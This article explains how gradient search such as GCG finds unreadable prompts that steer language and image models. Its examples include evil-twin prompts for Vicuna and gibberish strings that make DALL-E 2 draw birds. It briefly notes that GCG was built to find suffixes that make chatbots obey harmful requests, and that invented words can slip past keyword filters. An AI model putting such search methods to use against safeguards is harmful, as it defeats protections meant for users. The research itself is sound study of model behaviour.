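# Nonsensical optimized prompts that models interpret as meaningful

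## What an optimized nonsense prompt is and how it is found

A prompt is the text that someone gives a language model to respond to. Most prompts are ordinary sentences, but automated search also finds nonsense prompts, which are strings that people cannot read as an instruction or a statement but that still have a specific, repeatable effect on a model. They interest researchers because what a text makes a model do normally corresponds to what the text means to a person, and with these prompts it does not.

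Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, started from the request "Describe the star formation process." and collected 100 answers to it from Vicuna, a freely available chatbot model. They then searched for a different prompt that would make those same answers as probable as possible. The search ended at this string:

> Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect

Given that line, the chatbot explains how stars form. The researchers used KL divergence to measure how closely the string matches the original request. KL divergence expresses how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if the two are identical. The string scored 4.4. The researchers also asked GPT-4 to guess the prompt from the answers, and its guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", scored 16.3. The garbled line was much closer to the original in its effect on Vicuna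 than this fluent paraphrase was.

### Tokens, probability and perplexity

A language model receives text as tokens rather than as letters or words. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into these tokens, which come from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, while the tokenizer breaks rare words and misspellings into fragments. Byte pair encoding, a widespread way to build the vocabulary, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs together in a large body of text, until the vocabulary reaches the size its designers want.

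The tokenizer that Vicuna shares with the Llama models has 32,000 tokens. Melamed and colleagues removed every token that did not occur in a collection of English text, which eliminated about 15,000, nearly half the list. Much of the rest consists of word fragments. A search that can pick any token will therefore often pick a fragment such as "Produ" or a few Cyrillic letters. Tokenizers also differ between models. This complicated the search in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which used several models at once, because each model split the same string into a different number of tokens.

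At every point in a text the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole text d, made up of tokens d₁ to dₘ, after a prompt p:

P(d | p) = P(d₁ | p) × P(d₂ | p, d₁) × … × P(dₘ | p, d₁, …, dₘ₋₁)

If a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the whole answer has a probability of 0.01. Such products soon become tiny, so researchers use the negative natural logarithm, which is about 4.6 here. Perplexity, the usual measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, is the exponential of the average negative logarithm per token. In this example it is coincidentally also about 4.6, meaning that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 4.6 equally likely tokens.

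Perplexity can be measured for the answer given the prompt or for the prompt itself. A nonsense prompt gives its answer a low perplexity but has a very high perplexity itself. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) compared nonsense prompts, strings of random tokens and natural prompts on a Llama 2 model, and report average values of 11.7, 11.6 and 4.1. They call these values perplexities, but the figures only make sense as logarithms of perplexity. No model can average a perplexity below 32,000 on tokens drawn evenly at random from a list of 32,000, and the natural logarithm of 32,000 is already 10.4. Converted back, the perplexity is roughly 60 for natural prompts and over 100,000 for both nonsense prompts and random strings, so a nonsense prompt is about as improbable to the model as random text.

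Researchers can optimize a prompt without using tokens at all. A model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers called the token's embedding. Researchers can adjust these vectors directly to produce a soft prompt, a sequence of vectors that need not correspond to any tokens. Because vectors vary smoothly, ordinary gradient descent works on them, and Melamed and colleagues came steadily closer to the original prompt's effect as they supplied more sample answers. But a soft prompt isn't text, so nobody can type it into a chatbot, nor can they try it on a model with different embeddings. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, recall a 2021 observation that soft prompts decode into gibberish tokens. Those tokens only approximate the vectors and may not have the same effect. A nonsense prompt is a hard prompt, meaning it consists of real tokens from the start,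 so researchers can show the same prompt to a model and to a person.

### How the search works

Searching over real tokens is harder because a prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁹⁰ possible forms, with no smooth path from one to the next. Most studies that look for nonsense prompts in language models use greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which changes the prompt one token at a time.

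The search needs a string to start from. Cherepanova and Zou began with exclamation marks, while Melamed and colleagues tried both arbitrary tokens and a readable guess by GPT-4. For the request "Compare and contrast active listening and regular listening", GPT-4 guessed "What is the difference between active and regular listening?", and the search that started there ended at "priewererve difference between active and regular listeningUP", with a KL divergence of 4.7. The search that started from arbitrary tokens ended at a string in which little beyond "differences", "active" and "usual" is recognizable, with a KL divergence of 13.5. Readable words in a nonsense prompt may therefore be left over from the starting string.

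The method also needs a loss, a number that the search minimizes. In this case, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the target text, or of a whole set of target texts, given the prompt. The same method can use other losses. For example, *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) describes a version that scores a prompt by how well it matches a picture.

To compute the gradient, the method next represents each position in the prompt as a row of 32,000 numbers, all zero except for a 1 at the token in use. *ADAPT* (2026), which applies GCG to search for text that activates chosen features inside a model, explains that looking up a token in a list has no gradient, but multiplying this row by the table of embeddings gives the same vector and does have one. One forward and one backward pass through the model then give a slope for every token at every position. With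 20 positions, that makes 640,000 estimates of how a swap would change the loss.

The estimates are rough because a slope is reliable only for very small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. GCG therefore uses them only to shortlist swaps. In Cherepanova and Zou's runs, the shortlist held the 256 most promising tokens for each of 20 positions, or 5,120 swaps. The program drew 256 of these swaps at random, ran the model on each altered prompt and computed the exact loss. The prompt with the lowest loss became the starting point for the next round, and the search stopped after 1,000 rounds. Their figures work out to about half an hour per prompt on one data-centre graphics processor.

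This example of a single round uses made-up numbers. Suppose the target is an explanation of star formation, and the current prompt has three tokens, "Describe star birth", and a loss of 6.0. The program has drawn four swaps from its shortlist.

| Altered prompt | Loss estimated from the gradient | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| Describe nebula birth | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| Describe star cation | 4.8 | 4.9 |
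| Produ star birth | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| Describe star formation | 5.2 | 5.1 |

The swap with the best estimate raises the loss, which is why the exact evaluation is necessary. "Describe star cation" has the lowest loss, and the target is now about three times as probable as before. "Describe star formation" makes more sense to a reader, but its loss is 0.2 higher. The next round starts from "Describe star cation" and may well replace "Describe" or "star". As Cherepanova and Zou print it, the algorithm compares the altered prompts only with one another, so an unlucky draw can raise the loss for a round.

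### Why the result is unreadable

That procedure does not reward a prompt for being readable, because the loss includes the probability of the answer given the prompt but not the probability of the prompt itself. Nando Tezoh and colleagues treat this omission as central. They describe the search as finding the prompt that best explains an answer, regardless of how likely anyone was to write that prompt. For them, the natural fix is to add the missing term, so that the search minimizes −log P(answer | prompt) − log P(prompt).

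They tested this on 371 question-and-answer pairs with a small Llama model and prompts of ten tokens. Without the extra term, GCG often found prompts that made the answer much more probable than the real question did, but these prompts lost almost all fluency. With the term added, GCG started from random tokens still produced strings much less fluent than real questions. A different search came close to the fluency of real questions. It took a fluent first guess from a model trained to work backwards from answers to questions, then accepted or rejected small edits according to both terms. Its prompts made the answers slightly less probable than the real questions did.

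So the missing fluency term is only part of the explanation. A search that swaps single tokens probably has trouble turning gibberish into fluent text even when the objective rewards fluency, because several tokens would have to change together before the string began to look like a sentence. When Melamed and colleagues added a fluency term to their search, the prompts contained fewer strange tokens but matched the effect of the originals less well.

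The method's early history points the same way, since its first users did insist on readability. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, showed how to estimate the effect of every possible swap from one gradient, and used this to change single letters in news stories. Changing "mood" to "mooP" moved a report on Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech", while human readers sorted the altered stories almost as accurately as the clean ones (85.7 against 87.5 percent). When they swapped whole words and required the meaning to survive, they could create only 41 examples. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, dropped that requirement and looked for a few words that would mislead a classifier when placed before any input. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" before positive film reviews cut a model's accuracy on them from 86.2 to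 29.1 percent. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used a similar search to find out what models had learned in training. They shortlisted swaps by gradient, evaluated the shortlist exactly, and arrived at prompts such as "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". In 2023 Andy Zou (not the Zou of *Talking Nonsense*) and three co-authors built GCG on AutoPrompt to find suffixes that make chatbots comply with harmful requests. GCG shortlists swaps at every position at once, and this change helped. With Wikipedia sentences as targets on a Llama 2 model, Cherepanova and Zou found a working prompt in 40 percent of cases with GCG and 15 percent with AutoPrompt.

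### Four effects that are easy to confuse

Several of these papers describe models as "understanding" gibberish, but they use the word for quite different findings, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

By the loosest standard, a prompt succeeds if it makes an image model draw roughly the right kind of thing. Daras and Dimakis reported in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (2022) that the words "Apoploe vesrreaitais" made DALL-E 2 draw birds, and suggested that the model had a hidden vocabulary. They found the words by copying garbled lettering from the model's own pictures, not by gradient search. Raphaël Millière wrote in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (2022) that tokenization alone may explain some or all of the effect.

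Reproducing a natural prompt's answers is a stricter requirement. The star-formation string is an example of what Melamed and colleagues call an evil twin. It has to make each possible answer about as probable as the natural prompt does, and no single answer has to be likely.

Forcing one exact text is almost the opposite goal. Cherepanova and Zou's nonsense prompts, which they call LM Babel, make a model output a sentence chosen in advance, such as one saying that Hennepin Avenue is a major street in Minneapolis. The model's other possible answers don't count. A prompt can do this perfectly without having an effect like that of any natural prompt or containing anything that would help the model answer a question about Minneapolis.

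Nonsense text can also carry information the model can use, which is a separate effect. Duan and colleagues scramble a passage into what they call unnatural language, then ask the model ordinary questions about the passage, which it must answer from the scrambled version.

### What it would take to say that a model reads a string

People do more than react predictably when they read. Four tests allow a closer comparison between how a model processes a string and how a person reads, and a string can pass one test while failing the other three.

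One is sameness of effect, meaning that the string should lead to the same answers as a prompt with a known meaning. KL divergence measures this directly, but the star-formation example shows its limits. "What leads to the creation of new stars?" means nearly the same as the original request, yet it scored 16.3. With natural logarithms, that makes a typical answer to the original about 12 million times less probable after the paraphrase, compared with about 80 times less probable after the nonsense string. Differences in wording and length build up over a long answer. A low score therefore shows that two prompts have the same effect on a model, not that they mean the same thing.

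When an optimized string succeeds on the loss used to find it, this shows little more than that the search worked. A string is less likely to pass a test by accident if the search did not optimize for that test. Duan and colleagues rewarded only the recovery of the original passage from the scrambled one, and later asked questions about the passage's content, which had not been part of the search objective.

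Parts of a nonsense prompt sometimes seem to have their own meaning, as words do in ordinary language. Replacing "stars" with "planets" in an ordinary request changes the corresponding part of the answer, whereas replacing part of a prompt that worked only as a whole would break it. When Daras and Dimakis combined their gibberish for birds with their gibberish for bugs, they got images of birds eating bugs. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) reports "traces of compositionality" in prompts for language models. Replacing one token occasionally changed only a few words of the output, and the new words broadly reflected the new token's meaning.

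Finally, testing a string on other models can help rule out quirks of a single model. If the string affects only the model on which the search ran, it may exploit an accident of that model's training. Transfer to other models makes this less likely, but models can share a flaw. Wallace and colleagues looked for words that would mislead two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tried them on a third. Adding "nobody" to the start of the second sentence cut the third model's accuracy from 90.9 to 0.5 percent on pairs where that sentence did follow from the first, and had almost the same effect on the first two models. The models agreed because they had all learned the same shortcut from the same data, in which certain words were associated with certain verdicts, so their agreement was not evidence that any of them had interpreted the sentence's meaning.

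## Gibberish words in text-to-image models

*Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (Daras and Dimakis, 2022) reported that DALL-E 2 had a hidden vocabulary. At the time, OpenAI offered the model only through its own service, so Daras and Dimakis could send it prompts and look at the pictures but could not examine its internal workings. Their evidence therefore consists of observations of the model's output, with few counts.

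### Words copied out of pictures

DALL-E 2 drew objects well but usually garbled any writing that a prompt called for. Daras and Dimakis entered "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles" and used the garbled subtitles as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced dishes of vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. They guessed that the farmers were discussing birds getting into their crop. They repeated the experiment and found a longer string that sometimes produced bugs, and they took another string from a picture of two whales talking about food.

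| Prompt | What DALL-E 2 drew | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Apoploe vesrreaitais | Birds | More reliably than the other strings (no count) |
| Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons | Bugs and pests, otherwise mostly other animals | About half the images |
| Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons | Birds eating bugs | Some images but not all (no count) |
| Wa ch zod ahaakes rea | Seafood | No count |

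The bird string also worked inside English phrases. Asking for a cartoon of it produced cartoon birds, but asking for some other styles produced flying insects. Daras and Dimakis therefore describe its meaning more loosely as "something that flies".

*Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* acknowledges that some of the gibberish text produced unrelated images when used as a prompt, and that finding a string with a consistent effect took a lot of trial and error. The transcriptions were also approximate. Daras's web summary of the paper gives the bird string as "Apoploe vesrreaitars" and shortens the whales' caption to "Wa ch zod rea", but reports the same results. Unless these are mistakes, the effect does not depend on the exact letters.

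### Objections to the claim

Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst at the non-profit 80,000 Hours, tried the strings and posted his doubts on Twitter. Sankaran (2022) reported the exchange for The Independent in *Image-generating AI could be creating its own strange ‘secret language,’ research suggests*. When Hilton added "3d render" to the bug string, he got sea-related things instead of bugs. He thought the seafood was luck and that the results looked more like "stochastic, random noise" than a language. But he also found that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced images of birds every time, and accepted that there was something to explain.

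Daras replied with a new example, the word "tiboer", which had appeared in a picture of two men talking about soccer. The word produced images of sports about four times in ten. He added that unpredictable behaviour would matter even if it happened one time in ten.

The new example does not answer Hilton's charge of luck, because four in ten means little unless readers know how often other gibberish produces sports and how many strings Daras tried before he found this one. If, to use an invented figure, one gibberish string in ten led to a subject that an observer could connect with the original prompt, someone who tried thirty strings would expect about three successes even if the model had no hidden vocabulary. Selection also affected which pictures the public saw. As The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?* pointed out, the few people with access to DALL-E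 2 chose which of its many images to share.

The same article noted that DALL-E 2 could not flag a prompt as nonsense and always had to produce an image, so researchers could mistake a fallback image for evidence that a string has a meaning. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) investigates "default images", which appear in place of what the user wanted, and lists corrupted words such as "tractoajrte" among the prompts likely to trigger them. A single default image cannot explain the DALL-E 2 results, since one string produced birds and another produced vegetables. Default images are still a good reason for researchers to compare a promising string with other gibberish before they assign it a meaning.

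The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach accepted that the strings had consistent effects but not that the model was writing in its own language. In a Twitter thread, Bach (2022) called the connection between these effects and the lettering in the pictures "spurious". He argued that DALL-E 2 assembled letter-like shapes too coarsely to spell and printed different "secret words" every time. A random string could still correspond to a consistent kind of picture, because the model computes a visual equivalent for any text. If Bach was right, gibberish from any other source should work as well as gibberish copied from the pictures.

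### How a text encoder turns fragments into a picture

DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, a freely available image model, both rely on a text encoder called CLIP. CLIP consists of one network that turns a text into a vector and another that turns a picture into a vector of the same length. Its developers train the two together on captioned pictures, so that a picture's vector ends up close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. The measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

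similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

A made-up word goes through the same steps as a real one. The tokenizer never has to reject a word, because it can always fall back on shorter fragments. CLIP's layers then adjust the embeddings of these fragments in light of one another. The output becomes the condition for the image generator, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step. To make the picture follow the text more closely, the generator predicts the noise at each step both with and without the text, then exaggerates the difference by a factor s:

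final prediction = prediction without text + s × (prediction with text − prediction without text)

Experimenters have often set the guidance scale s to 9 in Stable Diffusion. At that strength, a made-up word whose vector leans only slightly towards birds could still produce a clear image of a bird.

Daras and Dimakis conjectured that CLIP, the text encoder, gives "Apoploe vesrreaitais" a vector close to that of "bird". The string would then be an adversarial example rather than a word, meaning that it exploits a flaw in the model.

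### Borrowed fragments and deliberate inventions

A more specific explanation is that "Apoploe" resembles the names of two bird families. Raphaël Millière observed in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* that it shares initial tokens, evidently "apo" and "plo", with Apodidae (swifts) and Ploceidae (weaverbirds). Daras and Dimakis had looked for misspelled words from other languages and found none, but such a search could easily miss fragments of two different names.

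Millière offered this only as a possibility, and a direct test would have to swap the fragments one at a time. "Apo" also begins "apology" and "apostle", so it is unlikely to evoke birds on its own. The overall look of the string may also contribute, since both "Apoploe vesrreaitais" and the bug string resemble the Latin names biologists give to species. This resemblance would make animals in general more likely, which fits the bug string mostly producing other animals when it failed to produce bugs.

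Millière's own experiments show that people can build such words on purpose. His first method, macaronic prompting, joins pieces of words for the same thing in several languages. He combined Italian "uccelli", French "oiseaux", German "Vögel" and Spanish "pájaros" into "uccoisegeljaros", and DALL-E 2 drew birds. He also made words for nine other subjects, from rabbits and cliffs to education and exasperation. He reports consistent results in samples he did not select by hand, but gives no success rates. Because such strings contain no forbidden word, a filter that only checks prompts against a word list can miss them.

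The pieces did not have to match the tokenizer's fragments. "Voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro" were made from the same bird words, cut at arbitrary points, and worked just as well. This weakens the idea that a made-up word must contain the tokens of a real one, although the tokenizer may still split the new string into useful fragments.

To test whether the words worked only on DALL-E 2, Millière tried them on DALL-E mini, a smaller model with a different design, training data and tokenizer. Many still worked, but "farpapmaripterling" gave butterflies on DALL-E 2 and mushrooms on DALL-E mini. Rearranging its pieces into "maripofarterling" gave butterflies on both. The bird word "voiscellpajaraux" gave houses on DALL-E mini. Millière suggests that the smaller model may have responded to the French look of the whole word, since the houses also looked French.

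His second method, evocative prompting, relies on this overall resemblance and need not use meaningful parts of real words. "Woldenbüchel" produced scenes like German or Austrian villages, and "Valtorigiano" produced scenes like old Italian towns. "Beaussoncour" produced a historic French town on DALL-E 2 but something like 17th-century French portraits on DALL-E mini. Invented Latin names produced images of living things, which Millière could steer by inserting English into the names. "Cutiosus adorablensis" produced cute mammals, and "watosus swimensis" produced aquatic animals.

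None of these words came from an image the model had generated, which supports Bach's view that the garbled lettering was not essential. They also show that people can sometimes interpret a made-up word much as the model does. Most English speakers would guess that "cutiosus adorablensis" is an appealing animal and that "Valtorigiano" is somewhere in Italy, though a reader who doesn't know the Italian or French words for birds would not understand "uccoisegeljaros". DALL-E 2 differs from such readers mainly in that it draws on more languages and cannot treat a word as unknown.

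### Searching for a string that matches a picture

Daras and Dimakis had suggested that researchers with access to CLIP could search for absurd prompts directly. Wen, Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, did so with a method they call PEZ. It starts from a picture and looks for tokens whose text vector is as close as possible to the picture's vector:

loss = 1 − similarity(text vector of the prompt, image vector of the picture)

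The search doesn't need to run the image generator. PEZ keeps a soft prompt made of continuous vectors. At each step it temporarily replaces every vector with the nearest real token, computes the gradient for that real prompt, and applies the gradient to the soft prompt. This lets small changes add up. Suppose the best token lies one unit away from the current one and each step moves the vector 0.1 units towards it. PEZ passes the halfway point on the sixth step and switches to the new token, whereas a method that permanently moved the vector to the nearest token after every step would never leave the current one. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* describes a run of 3,000 steps that returns the prompt with the highest similarity.

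Wen and colleagues took 100 pictures from each of four collections, searched for eight-token prompts, and used the prompts to generate new pictures with Stable Diffusion 2. They compared the new pictures with the originals using a larger CLIP model that had not been part of the search. The main competing method was CLIP Interrogator, which writes a caption and adds phrases from a bank of more than 100,000.

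| Prompt | Tokens | LAION (web images) | MS COCO (everyday photos) | Celeb-A (celebrities) | Lexica.art (AI art) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |
| Soft prompt | 8 | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |

With eight tokens, PEZ performed almost as well as a tool that used nearly ten times as many. Soft prompts did much worse, although Stable Diffusion 2 and the CLIP model used in the search have the same text encoder. Unrestricted vectors can probably lower the loss without improving the generated images. Restricting the search to real tokens seems to limit this problem but does not fully prevent it. Longer prompts always fitted the target vector better, but the images stopped improving beyond about 16 tokens.

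The prompts mix real words with gibberish. One that captures a drawing style begins "resonvillains stargazing illustration tutorials sma", and one for a night scene contains "milkyway" and "campfire", the two main things in the picture. Wen and colleagues note that the real words carry much of the information. They did not test whether deleting the gibberish changed the pictures, so their scores don't show how much it contributed. PEZ is therefore good evidence that a short, odd-looking string can specify a picture, but weaker evidence that the gibberish in the string helps to do so.

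### Spelling and shape

Millière's place names suggest that the spelling of an unknown word can alone carry some meaning. *Kiki or Bouba?* (Alper and Averbuch-Elor, 2023) tested a simple case of this with proper controls. Most people shown a spiky shape and a round one call the spiky one "kiki" and the round one "bouba". Psychologists call such links between sound and meaning sound symbolism.

Alper and Averbuch-Elor generated every word that fits a fixed pattern instead of picking promising examples. Each word has three syllables, and the first and last are identical. "Sharp" words use the consonants p, t, k, s, h and x with the vowels e and i, as in "kitaki". "Round" words use b, d, g, m, n and l with o and u, as in "bodubo". Both kinds may contain a. This gives 18 possible syllables of each kind and 18 × 18 = 324 words. For every word, Stable Diffusion 2 generated 50 pictures from a prompt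 for "a 3D rendering" of an object, with the word describing the object's shape. The researchers used CLIP to convert the pictures into vectors, averaged the vectors, and measured how far the average leaned towards ten adjectives such as "spiky" and away from ten such as "plump".

A randomly chosen sharp word scores higher than a randomly chosen round word 74 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. When the researchers applied the same measure to CLIP's text vectors, without any pictures, the figure was 77 percent. Since Stable Diffusion 2 uses CLIP's text encoder and CLIP also scored the pictures, a shared quirk could have inflated the first figure. The researchers also asked people to match pairs of pictures with pairs of words. A hundred participants were right 73 percent of the time for "kiki" and "bouba", but for randomly chosen words, 75 participants were right only 55 percent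 of the time. A statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and questions put the rates higher, at 89 and 78 percent, but the raw 55 percent suggests that the average invented word has a faint effect.

The models had no access to sound, so they must have picked up the pattern from spelling. Alper and Averbuch-Elor found little sign that the training pictures had included the kiki-bouba experiment, and they think the models more likely learned from correlations across ordinary words. They leave open whether the models learned anything beyond links between letters and shapes.

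Sound symbolism may also help explain the "Crungus", a creature that users of image models discovered in 2022 by typing the made-up word. *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes that the word combines the "cr-" of "crash" and "crush", the "-ung-" of "fungus" and "dungeon", and the Latin ending "-us", and that each pushes the text encoder in a similar direction. If so, new words assembled from such pieces should give more coherent pictures than random strings of similar length. That comparison would supply the baseline that the original DALL-E 2 observations lacked.

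### Models with other text encoders

The Crungus study uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, which depends on CLIP. Many newer image models also use T5, a language model trained only on text. Daras and Dimakis had wondered whether a hidden vocabulary would appear without CLIP, and the best evidence so far is indirect. When Alper and Averbuch-Elor repeated their test on DeepFloyd-IF, which encodes text with T5, sharp words outscored round ones 63 percent of the time. The effect was smaller than in Stable Diffusion 2, but they generated only one low-resolution image per word instead of averaging 50, so the encoder may not be the cause.

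Newer models still produce garbled lettering. *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (2025) reports that invented text was "ubiquitous" in images of newspapers, calligraphy and blackboards full of formulas from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, two models that combine CLIP with T5. Anyone could therefore repeat the 2022 method on these models, but the garbled text would not necessarily work as a prompt.

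A post by the database company Weaviate, *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, reports one attempt on DALL-E 3 and gives no success rate. Prompted with "cagama gur gerano", words taken from a picture of two farmers discussing fantasy creatures, the model produced a fantasy creature. OpenAI's services normally have a language model rewrite a prompt before DALL-E 3 receives it, so the picture may have resulted more from the rewriting than from the gibberish.

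### Whether "vocabulary" is the right word

A vocabulary consists of words with reasonably stable meanings. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" comes closest to being such a word, since even Hilton got birds from it every time. The meanings need not be perfectly stable, because DALL-E 2 did not give ordinary words a single meaning either. In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) wrote 17 prompts around ambiguous words and generated 12 images for each. About 80 percent of the images showed both senses at once. "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium" produced both the animal and a wooden bat in 11 of 12 images. Both are established meanings of "bat", but no known meaning of Hilton's bug string connects bugs with the sea creatures it produced when he asked for a different style of picture.

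The pictures of birds eating bugs show that both gibberish strings affected the image, but not that the prompt's grammar determined which animal ate which. The combination depended on the English word "eating", and birds eat bugs far more often than bugs eat birds, so reversing the two strings would have been a better test. Rassin and colleagues found that DALL-E 2 often ignored grammar even in plain English. Asked for "a fish and a gold ingot", it drew a golden fish in all 12 images, and it drew none when they left out "gold".

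The weakest part of the claim that DALL-E 2 has a "hidden vocabulary" is how little that vocabulary covers. Daras and Dimakis found only a few usable strings, all for things that can be drawn, and they supplied every verb and style in English. If DALL-E 2 had its own word for vegetables, that word should have appeared repeatedly in its pictures about vegetables, but Bach reports different lettering each time. Millière's macaronic method could in principle supply a word for almost any subject, but it borrows from German, Italian, French and Spanish words. The term "hidden vocabulary" therefore suggests far more order than anyone has found. DALL-E 2 had a few strong associations with particular strings and many weaker ones with the spelling of real words.

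## Nonsense prompts that reproduce the answers to a natural prompt

With DALL-E 2, researchers could only judge whether a string had worked by looking at the pictures. With a language model whose weights are public, they can compute the probability of any answer and so measure how closely a nonsense prompt imitates a natural one. Melamed and colleagues did this for 100 ordinary requests to find out whether a prompt must be understandable to people to get the desired behaviour from a model. They call the resulting strings "evil twins" of the requests, "evil" because people cannot read them.

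### The divergence between two prompts

The researchers compare a natural prompt p* with a candidate p by looking at the answers the model gives to p*. For each answer d, they subtract the log-probability of d after p from its log-probability after p*. The KL divergence is the average of these differences:

KL(p* ‖ p) = average over answers d to p* of [log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)]

The measure is lopsided because it averages only over answers to the original prompt. Suppose the model answers a request with A half the time and B the other half. Under prompt X, it gives A and B with probability 0.25 each and produces unrelated text the rest of the time. Under prompt Y, it gives A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01.

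KL for X = ½ log(0.5 / 0.25) + ½ log(0.5 / 0.25) = 0.69

KL for Y = ½ log(0.5 / 0.99) + ½ log(0.5 / 0.01) = 1.61

X gets the better score, even though half its output is irrelevant and Y always leads to a proper answer. The measure penalizes a prompt heavily for rarely producing one of the original prompt's answers, but only lightly for adding new ones. In principle, a prompt could score 4.3 while producing the original's answers 1.4 percent of the time, as long as it produced them in the same proportions as the original. A prompt with a low divergence may therefore not usually work, so someone still has to check what the model writes.

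Melamed and colleagues say they chose KL divergence partly because it limits the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two prompts give to any set of answers. This distance can never exceed 1, and Pinsker's inequality limits it to at most √(KL / 2), so the inequality is informative only when the divergence is below 2. At a divergence of 4.3, the limit is 1.47, which rules nothing out. Only one of the five twins at the start of the paper has a divergence below 2, at 1.6. The abstract's claim that twins "provably elicit similar behavior" is therefore too strong for most of these examples.

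### Why the search needs only the answers

Nobody can average over every possible answer, so the researchers estimate the divergence from a sample of n answers, d₁ to dₙ:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ [log P(dᵢ | p*) − log P(dᵢ | p)]

The first term is the same for every candidate, so the search only needs to minimize −Σ log P(dᵢ | p). A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so this is the same as maximizing P(d₁ | p) × … × P(dₙ | p), the probability of getting the whole sample from p. Minimizing the estimated divergence is therefore a maximum-likelihood problem, in which the goal is to find the prompt that makes the sampled answers most likely. In the example above, a sample with one A and one B has a probability of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 under X and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 under Y, so X is again the better choice.

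The search no longer needs p*, so anyone with a set of answers and access to the model can look for a prompt that reproduces them. A language model can also read the answers and guess the question, which gave the researchers readable prompts to compare with their twins.

### One hundred requests to Vicuna

The 100 requests came from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions for training chatbots, and Vicuna-7B answered each one 100 times. GPT-4 used the answers to generate five short prompts that might have led to them, and the researchers picked one at random. They then ran GCG both from arbitrary tokens (a cold start) and from the prompt they had picked (a warm start).

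One of the requests was "Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI." GPT-4 guessed "What are some issues that might be caused by the use of AI?", which had a divergence of 14.0. The search that started from this guess ended at the following string, which also contains a character that does not print:

> True Нау ју problem которы vil causedә To use zou AI

The twin's divergence was 4.3. Its words "caused", "use" and "AI" come from GPT-4's guess. GPT-4 wrote "issues" rather than "problem", so the search must have found "problem" through the answers. The second and third words look like "Hay jy", but on the research group's page, George Washington University's *Intriguing properties of language models*, they are in Cyrillic letters, which the tokenizer treats as different from the Latin letters they resemble.

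Raising e to the power of a divergence turns it into a ratio of probabilities. A typical answer to the original request is about 74 times less probable after the twin (e^4.3) and about 1.2 million times less probable after the paraphrase (e^14.0). These ratios are for whole answers. Assuming an answer has 200 tokens, the twin makes each token about 2 percent less probable on average, and the paraphrase about 7 percent. The drop may be uneven across tokens, since an answer to "Offer an opinion" may well open differently from an answer to "What are some issues", and a few improbable opening words could account for most of the paraphrase's divergence of 14.0.

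The researchers also counted how often each kind of search got closer to the original than the others did. They included the two searches meant to produce more readable twins, one with a fluency term and one limited to English tokens.

| Search | Closer than GPT-4's guess | Closer than the ordinary warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 54% | 10% |
| Warm start | 92% | – |
| Warm start with fluency term | 81% | 30% |
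| Warm start with English tokens only | 94% | 56% |

A warm start should usually beat GPT-4's guess, because it begins with that guess and then lowers the number used to compare them over many rounds, so the 92 percent is less impressive than it looks. In a few cases the search found no improvement and returned the guess unchanged, as with "Calculate 7 multiplied by 5." The cold start is a better test of what the search can do alone, and it did only about as well as GPT-4.

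Neither attempt at readability improved the match. The fluency term made it worse on most prompts. Removing the non-English tokens made no statistically significant difference, so the Cyrillic letters and accented fragments are not essential, and the strings found without them are still gibberish. Comparisons between the variants are somewhat noisy because each started from a different GPT-4 guess. For "When were atomic weapons first used?", the ordinary warm start began with a poor guess (28.3) and reached 4.4, while the search with the fluency term began with a good one (6.3) and reached 0.7.

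For some prompts, no version of the search found a string that closely reproduced the answers. The best string for "I started eating healthier.", which is a statement rather than a request, still had a divergence of 17.7. For a long question about a table of transactions, no string scored below 17. Melamed and colleagues acknowledge that GCG is not always stable and suggest searches that can change several tokens at once or vary the length of the prompt.

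### Readable words inside the twins

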